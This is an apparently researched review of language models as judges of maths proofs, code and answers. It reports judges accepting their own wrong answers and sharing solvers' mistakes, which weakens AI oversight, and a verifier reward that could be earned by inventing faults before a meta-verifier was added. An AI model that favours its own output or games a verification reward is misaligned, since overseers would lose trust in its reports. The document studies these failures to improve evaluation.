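| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 2.2 |

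Claude Opus 4.8 was far better than gpt-oss-120b at writing proofs, but the two performed almost identically as judges, and both accepted most of the invalid proofs. The researchers selected proofs on which a smaller judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so all these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

Kong and colleagues then compared proving and judging on 31 doctoral-level problems, using 11 model settings. Better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs for the right reasons (rank correlation 0.784). But proving ability correlated only weakly with the overall judging score (0.214), because some of the best provers also rejected many valid proofs.

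This is nearly the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found, where judges failed on hard problems mainly by rejecting correct solutions. The type of problem may explain the difference. If a problem has a numerical answer, a judge that gets the wrong number has a reason to reject a correct solution. A proof has no final answer to compare, so a judge that can't see the flaw has no reason to object. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly reports that judges looking for improper shortcuts in solutions to science problems tended to miss the shortcut when the problem was beyond their own ability.

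The wrongful rejections of proofs also had a different cause. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. When it wrongly accepted proofs, most of the flaws it missed were unjustified steps, false claims or incomplete arguments. It made relatively few of these errors in its own proofs, so a model can overlook the kinds of mistakes it usually avoids making.

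The choice of judge may matter less for competition-level proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, though up to about 25% less consistent.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Zhou and colleagues also used the judges as filters. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions, discarded those the judge rejected, and calculated the chance that a solution picked at random from the rest was correct. If the judge rejected all 64, they kept them all.

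If a solver is right with probability s, and the judge accepts a share T of correct solutions and a share F of wrong ones, then the expected share of correct solutions among those accepted, called the precision, is:

sT/[sT + (1 − s)F]

Suppose 30% of solutions are correct (s) and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones (T). If it rejects 68% of wrong solutions, as Qwen2.5-72B did for the weaker solver, it accepts the other 32% (F), and keeping only the accepted solutions raises the share that are correct from 30% to about 55%. If it rejects only 17% of wrong solutions, as Qwen2.5-72B did for the stronger solver, the share rises to just 32%. The below-chance judge from the first table, with T at 20% and F at 40%, would lower the share to 18%.

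Balanced accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a filter is. The judge in the second row of that table has a balanced accuracy of only 60%, but every solution it accepts is correct. Another judge with the same balanced accuracy might accept all correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones, which would raise the share of correct solutions only from 30% to 35%. A judge that can rarely solve the problem can therefore be a useful filter, provided there are enough samples and its mistakes differ from the solver's.

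When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, weak to middling solvers, whose mistakes were easier to catch, gained the most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering reduced Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. A weaker solver can therefore come close to a stronger one when the same good judge filters both.

On the same problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time. After GPT-4o filtered its solutions, accuracy was 95.4%, about the same as when GPT-4o solved the problems itself (95.2%). GPT-4o used 193 tokens on average to judge a solution and 482 to write one. Qwen3-4B used another 551 tokens per solution, so using both models saves money only if Qwen3-4B's tokens are much cheaper than GPT-4o's.

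As a judge, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and with strong solvers. Filtering with either judge added at most about 10 points in those cases. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and on hard ones neither judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones well enough to help much.

Sampling more solutions can't make up for a judge that accepts wrong ones. Iyengar shows that if a system picks at random from the accepted solutions, its chance of giving a correct answer to a problem after N samples is:

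precision × [1 − (1 − A)ᴺ]

Here A is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. In the example above where filtering raised the share of correct solutions to about 55%, A is 49.4%. The chance of a correct answer is already 51% after four samples, and more samples cannot raise it above 55%.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed eight language models' verdicts on a Llama model's solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. A single verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, so balanced accuracy stayed at about 71%. On graduate-level science questions, where wrong answers were less likely to fool most of the judges, using nine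 verdicts instead of one raised the system's success rate by 4.8 points when it chose from 64 solutions.

Rejecting a correct solution does the most harm when there are few others to choose from. In another of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent tried to fix real software bugs, and a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. When the agent made only one attempt per bug, discarding every fix rated below 50% lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there were no others to replace them.

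## Do judges accept wrong answers that resemble their own?

Judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own, especially when a model judges its own solutions. Much of this seems to happen because the judge makes the same mistake as the solver, or judges hard problems poorly no matter who wrote the answer. Some large models also favor their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers to the same question.

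A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver can be more confident in the wrong answer after writing out a full analysis, like the judge that repeats the sign error in the triangle problem. The harm depends on how often the judge and solver make the same mistake.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. One dataset had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

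Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the overlap, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Open-ended mathematics problems allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, so models should agree on a wrong answer by chance less often.

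Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's similarity to the model it judges affects its verdicts in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

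All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own. This held after controlling for each model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't remove this bias if the two models tend to make the same errors.

### When is self-preference justified?

A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two cases by using questions with known answers. The questions were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), a set of short Python tasks (MBPP+) and 1,000 factual questions from MMLU. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Judges could declare a tie, and contradictory verdicts counted as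 ties.

The researchers then looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge in which it preferred that answer anyway.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be high because the model's own answers were usually right. When it compared its answers with those of Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, it chose its own every time that answer was wrong, yet it still judged 98.8% of the pairs correctly. A judge that always chose its own answer would have done at least as well, so this accuracy is little evidence that the model was checking the solutions.

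Qwen2.5-72B's harmful propensity was 73% on factual questions and 63% on code. Among the eleven judges, better solvers tended to have higher rates on mathematics and factual questions, but the trend was weaker on code. For comparison, a judge that picked "A", "B" or "tie" at random would prefer its own wrong answer in a third of pairs.

The 86% figure is less certain than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally, even though some of their rates come from very few problems. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the rate was 53%.

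In these tests, the judges gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning. Chen and colleagues then repeated the tests with a prompt that let the judges reason first, and with versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows the average harmful propensity for five models, calculated from the published results.

| Reasoning before the verdict | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
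|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 52% | 66% |
| Short, from the same models | 29% | 32% | 54% |
| Long, from the DeepSeek versions | 22% | 11% | 49% |

The first two rows are the fairer comparison because the same models judged the same answers. The DeepSeek versions judged answers they had written, so they faced a different set of mistakes. The smaller improvement on factual questions makes sense, since reasoning can expose an arithmetic slip but often can't supply a missing fact. Where the rate fell, some of the avoided mistakes may have become ties rather than correct verdicts.

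### What if another model wrote the wrong answer?

A judge that can't solve a problem may choose the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much of this poor judging for self-preference. They repeated four of those studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with an added baseline.

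The baseline starts with a pair in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is correct. The researchers replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then compare the probability that the judge gives to each wrong answer, and count only the difference as self-preference.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20 percentage points higher than the 34.1% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower probability than other models' wrong answers, 32.9% against 37.6%. The next table averages the published results for all eleven judges.

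| Questions | Probability given to own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Judges with a statistically significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 32.7% | 4.4 points | 7 of 11 |
| Factual questions (MMLU) | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 of 11 |

Across all nine datasets, which also cover tasks such as translation and summarization, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Judges differed widely, and in this average those that preferred other models' mistakes offset those that preferred their own. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the share was 37%, but that figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

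Other experiments support both sides of this argument. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found that a model's tendency to judge an answer correct depended on how hard the answer was to evaluate, and that the model readily rejected clearly wrong answers. But in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The analysis adjusted for each judge's leniency and how convincing each solver's errors were.

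Roytburg and colleagues' baseline is a good test of whether authorship matters, but it can't show that shared mistakes are harmless. If the judge and another model make the same sign error, the judge may accept both wrong answers for the same reason. The baseline would then show no self-preference, even though both verdicts were wrong.

The researchers also tested replacements that had the same wrong final answer as the judge's own. On average over mathematics, code and factual questions, three large judges (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) still gave their own version 8 to 13 points more. The other eight gave their own version no extra points. Since the final answers matched, the three large judges were probably responding to the wording or the steps of the solution.

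Short written reasoning did not reliably remove the excess. On mathematics, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 with it, while for Qwen2.5-32B it was 12.4 points without and 8.3 with. On code, it was at most about 4 points for each of the five judges that reasoned first. The runs with reasoning covered many more wrong answers than the runs without, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, for which Chen and colleagues had found the lowest rates.

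### Claude's own pairs on JudgeBench

JudgeBench's second set of pairs, which Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, shows a different way a model can struggle to judge its own answers. It has 270 pairs, including 34 on mathematics and 31 on code.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |
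| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell far more than any other judge's. The new set's larger share of general-knowledge questions explains little of this drop. If Claude had kept its original accuracy in each subject, its overall accuracy on the new set would have been 63.8%.

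Ordinary self-preference can't explain the drop either, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair. A more likely cause is JudgeBench's filter, which in this set kept only questions that Claude had answered inconsistently. When Claude judges such a pair, it may work out the right answer or repeat the wrong one, much as it did when solving. Another judge may find some of the same questions easy. Claude's accuracy would therefore probably fall on this set even if it treated its own answers like any others.

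### Verifier gain

The main practical question is whether a judge's verdicts lead to better answers. Lu and colleagues measure this with verifier gain, the judge's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. This equals the improvement in accuracy from sampling solutions until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts.

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and two judges assess its solutions:

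| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| The solver itself | 58 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 64.4% | 4.4 points |

The solver accepts more of the correct solutions, but it adds little as a judge because it also accepts most of the wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution has zero gain, however good the solver is.

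Lu and colleagues had 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge, but not programming. In the main comparison, 21 of the models also served as judges. The gains from judging were smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from judging their own solutions.

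Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so it must be small when the solver is strong. When a strong model judges its own answers, the solver is strong, whereas its average gain for other families includes many weaker solvers. Weaker solvers' mistakes are also easier to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found.

Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by converting the solutions of 12 models into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring how similar they were. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong solutions when its text was more similar to their own. For judges from other families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. These correlations don't adjust for the solver's strength, but Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern after controlling for accuracy.

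### Why might training for reasoning widen the gap?

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after the training that improved their reasoning. After training, the models solved problems better and gained more from judging other families' solutions. But they accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from judging their own work.

One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1% to 2% by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Keyword counts are only a rough measure of checking.

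If the explanation is right, a model can look like a worse judge of its own solutions without losing any ability. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 40 of 100 solutions and can recognize 24 of them. If it doesn't check its work while solving, its later review rejects 24 of the 40 wrong solutions, or 60%. If it finds and fixes those 24 while solving, only the 16 it can't recognize are left, and its later review rejects none of them. A judge that misses different mistakes could still catch some of the 16.

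*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct in text from someone else. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents began a check after 99.5% of their completed attempts but still accepted many wrong solutions. They also repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

### Does a second model help with code?

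Changing the judge clearly helps only if the new one makes different mistakes and is good enough at the task. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by a GPT model with reviews by the original model in a fresh session. On code, the GPT model found 40.0% of the errors, and the original model found 36.7%. But only 35.6% of the GPT model's reports were correct, compared with 46.9% for the original model. The original model therefore had the higher F1 score, which combines the two rates, at 40.7% against 37.2%.

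Using a judge from a different company may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies, including some that write no text, tended to make the same errors when grading work against written criteria. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders rather than a weakness the judges share.

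## Can a judge check a solution it could not have found?

Yes, if the solution contains enough detail for the judge to check it without having to solve the problem. A completed Sudoku grid and a proof written in small steps both do, but a bare number usually doesn't. On olympiad proofs, models still agree with expert graders less than the experts agree with each other. A reference solution, a code interpreter or a formal proof checker can make up for some of a judge's weaknesses, though each has limits.

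### Puzzles that are easier to check than to solve

In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Solving a hard puzzle can take many failed attempts. To check a completed grid, a judge only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits and that the starting digits haven't changed.

Boolean satisfiability has the same property. The task is to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In the 3SAT version, the formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and at least one part of every clause must hold. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible assignments, but checking one means reading each clause once. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every large formula quickly, although nobody has proved this.

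The advantage doesn't extend to every claim about a puzzle. For example, no known method can quickly confirm every correct claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

### What must a mathematical answer contain?

Some mathematical answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, a judge can substitute a proposed solution into an equation and see whether the two sides match. Most final answers can't be checked this way, so the judge needs to see the steps.

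An example comes from Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which this holds for all real numbers a, b and c:

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

The answer is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. A judge that sees only this number has to solve most of the problem itself. A judge that also sees the written solution can check its two steps instead. First, by Minkowski's inequality, a standard theorem, the left side is at least √(x² + (3 − x)²), where x = a + b + c. Second, the expression under that root equals 2(x − 3/2)² + 9/2, which is at least 9/2, so the root is at least 3√2/2. A judge that would not have thought of Minkowski's inequality can still check both steps.

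These steps show that 3√2/2 works, but not that every larger constant fails, and the published solution doesn't address this. Setting a = b = c = 1/2 fills the gap, because the left side then equals 3√2/2. A judge can easily confirm this but first has to notice the gap, and checking every line may not reveal it unless the judge knows what a complete argument would contain.

Models can sometimes use a list of options to confirm an answer that they fail to derive without it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers were formulas or similar expressions, and models' accuracy fell by 10% to 20%. Some of that drop is the loss of lucky guesses. But on one question about finite groups, Qwen3-235B had found the right answer by working backward from the options, and without them it overlooked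 a case and answered incorrectly.

### Which tasks gain most from a judge?

Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks by verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only solutions that the judge accepts. The gain was largest on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and the AIME competition problems, and smaller on matrix multiplication, common sense, graduate-level science, and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

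The low gains on knowledge questions make sense, because checking a stated fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. For matrix multiplication, which tests calculation, the researchers' explanation is that there is no shortcut for checking a product, so the judge has to multiply the matrices again.

A shortcut exists, but it saves little work on matrices this small. If C is the product of A and B, then A(Bx) = Cx for any column of numbers x. A judge can pick x at random and compare the two sides, which takes 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, compared with 64 for the full product. The saving grows quickly with size, but one random test can miss an error.

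The Sudoku and 3SAT gains also don't show that a model can check puzzles far beyond its ability to solve them, because these puzzles were easy to solve. Each Sudoku had only 12 empty cells out of 81. The 3SAT formulas had at most eight variables and eight clauses, so there were at most 256 possible assignments, and a random one would satisfy a typical eight-clause formula about a third of the time. In the published example, all six clauses contain the variable d, so setting d to true satisfies the formula.

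### One general judge or several specialized ones?

Proofs are a harder test because a judge has to assess the whole argument. Sheng and colleagues first asked a single general-purpose model to assess both the answer and the reasoning in solutions to olympiad-level inequality problems. Its judgments agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They then divided the work among five judges, each checking for one kind of fault.

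| Judge | What it checks for | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | An answer that doesn't match the key | 100% | 100 |
| Toy case | A general claim based only on particular numbers | 91% | 91 |
| Logical gap | Missing or unjustified steps | 96% | 96 |
| Approximation | Rounded values where exact ones are needed | 96% | 96 |
| Computation | Arithmetic mistakes | 71% | 80 |

The average F1 score was 93, or 91 without the final-answer judge, which had an answer key. A narrow question probably helps because a judge that doesn't know how to prove the inequality can still notice that a solver tested only a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3.

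A solution passes only if all five judges accept it, so their errors can add up. If the four step judges erred independently, all four would be right on only about 60% of solutions. The overall verdict could still be correct in some of the other cases, for example when two judges reject a bad solution but only one has a valid reason.

Sheng and colleagues used these judges to grade 29 models on 200 new problems. On average, the models gave the right answer 43% of the time, but only 5% of their solutions passed every check. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, from 71.5% to 6%. The exact figures depend on how strict and accurate the judges are, but they suggest that many solutions with correct answers contain faulty reasoning. This is a problem for the tests described earlier that label solutions by their final answers alone.

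### Checking the critic

The proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* works without a reference solution. To train it, experts scored proofs of contest problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier wrote a summary of any faults and then gave its own score. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

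This reward did not depend on whether the reported faults were real, so a verifier that scored a bad proof 0 received full marks even if it had invented the error it described. The developers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the verifier's analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The developers used the meta-verifier's ratings both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so the real gain in quality may be smaller.

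Checking a criticism is often easier than finding a fault, because the alleged fault has already been located. The developers used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a fault. If the votes upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they upheld no reported fault, the proof received a 1. The developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

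The final model both wrote and checked proofs, keeping a pool of candidates and revising them in response to criticism. Experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Each proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This is good evidence that a model can recognize a correct proof that it rarely produces, but weaker evidence about problems it could never solve.

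The developers also found that a model without this training judged its own proofs poorly. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults.

### How well do newer models grade proofs?

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

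The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. Given both a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 using standard methods. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. The researchers attribute the lower scores without them to the extra work of deriving a correct solution before grading. However, the reference material raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, and some small models did worse with it because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

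Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method that makes grading more like checking. A model writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the justifications are, returning more often to the promising ones. Compared with majority votes over 16 ordinary gradings, this raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet help with new mathematics.

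Deciding whether a proof passes is easier than giving it an exact grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges olympiad proofs with reference solutions and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a better guide. It was 0.68 for Claude and about 0.65 for Gemini.

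Two much cheaper open models did about as well, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that, without references, smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate than leading ones. The gap may disappear here because having a reference makes a proof easier for a weaker model to judge.

Grayzel also had three cheap judges grade all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. The next table gives their true positive and true negative rates, calculated from the published figures.

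| Judge or rule | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 90% |
| Accept if at least two judges accept | 91% | 84% |
| Accept if all three accept | 78% | 93% |

When all three judges had to agree, they accepted fewer bad proofs but also rejected more good ones. Even then, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

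Experts can also apply different standards to the same proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, has one set of criteria for students, based on the definitions in their course, and another for experts, which allows trivial steps to go unstated. It reports that standard model judging correlates poorly with expert judgment. Some of a judge's apparent errors, such as GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs for leaving out steps that are conventionally omitted, could come from applying the wrong standard.

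### Running code

A judge with a code interpreter can run a calculation instead of working it out in text. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check each solution in two directions. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the previous one. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. In both, the model plans its checks, can write and run Python code, and then gives a verdict. The researchers first trained it on about 15,000 examples of successful checks, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

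The table shows the share of problems answered correctly when each judge chose among 128 solutions.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with ordinary reasoning | 92.2% | 72.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with two-way checks and code | 93.3% | 79.0% | 53.3% |

The AIME gain is five problems out of 30. On GSM8K, a scalar step-by-step reward model scored 95.4%, higher than both. The trained judge also raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench programming problems from 57.1% to 70.9%, although its method was designed mainly for mathematics.

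Code execution explains only part of these gains. Even without the interpreter, the new judge did much better than the original model, and when it had the interpreter, it ran code only 1.6 times per solution on average. The two checks together took about 8,300 tokens and 323 seconds, compared with 2,600 tokens and 119 seconds for ordinary reasoning.

An interpreter can only run the calculation that the judge gives it. Sheng and colleagues' computation judge also used Python, yet it was the least accurate of their five judges. It had to extract expressions from the solution and translate them into code, and either step could introduce an error. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also make two equal numbers appear different. Testing an inequality at a thousand points can disprove it, but can't prove that it holds everywhere.

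With programs, the judge still has to choose useful inputs, such as n = 1 for the prime-testing function described earlier.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges are more reliable when they have correct reference answers, but comparing two answers isn't always simple because the same value can be written in many forms, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which o3 and a rule-based program disagreed about whether a complex mathematical answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 158 of them. The sample leaves out cases where both made the same mistake, so it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy.

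A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the reference answers to factual questions, for example from the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or to an unrelated person. The judges were supposed to accept any answer that matched the reference they were given. The next table shows their accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type.

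| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In most of the new errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the replacement reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question. This suggests that the judges could follow the grading instructions but often relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. GPT-5 was much less affected, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

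Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Writing out its reasoning may have made the model more likely to reject a reference that was obviously wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem: most of their judges followed incorrect references. Judges may defer to references on specialist questions but override them on familiar facts, which could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues didn't test mathematics, where a judge could be as confident in an answer it had worked out incorrectly as it is in a familiar fact. Some small judges in *SLMJury* became less accurate when they reasoned with the answer key in view, possibly for this reason.

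### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker removes the need to trust a language model's reading of a proof. In Lean, a widely used system, both the statement and the proof are written in a precise programming language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules and from results already proved. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not any available judge could have found it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has used Lean to reach medal-level performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

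Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what its author intended. One of the USA Mathematical Olympiad problems that Ospanov and colleagues used shows how the two can differ. Given positive integers k and d, the task is to prove that there is a number N such that, for every odd n greater than N, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The same N has to work for every n.

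Suppose a translator reverses the order of the quantifiers and writes that, for every odd n, there is an N such that the claim holds if n is greater than N. The solver can then choose N = n. Since n is never greater than itself, there is nothing left to prove. Lean would accept this proof, although it has no bearing on the original problem.

Translation errors do occur. *TaoBench* (2026) tests models that write formal proofs, using textbook exercises and equivalent versions based on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Three human reviewers compared the versions and corrected 11 of the Mathlib ones. Each reviewer assessed 70 exercises, including 30 that all three assessed. If there was no other overlap, they covered 150 exercises and corrected about 7% of them. A language model had also compared the versions, so formal checking can still depend on a model's judgment at the translation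 stage.

Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover the full range of research mathematics.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Developers can also correct a judge statistically, using a small number of human labels. Suppose they want to know how often a new model's solutions are correct. A judge labels a large set of solutions, and people label a smaller set that the judge has also labeled. The corrected estimate is:

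judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set

If the judge accepts 81% of the small set and people accept only 75%, the judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high. If it accepts 80% of the large set, the corrected estimate is therefore 80 − 6 = 74%. This correction removes the judge's average bias, but the precision of the estimate depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

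*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much a judge's labels can reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate a model. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, combining n human labels with the judge's labels gives an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone would give, however many solutions the judge labels. The limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the two sets of right-or-wrong labels. When the judge's labels are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's solutions, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

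For example, suppose 90% of a model's solutions are correct. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Another judge with 90% accuracy might reject all the wrong solutions and an equal number of correct ones. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44, so 556 human labels could give the same precision as 1,000 without a judge.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings rarely exceeded half and were often much smaller. The clear exceptions were cases where a strong judge evaluated a much weaker model. The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for training or for choosing among solutions.

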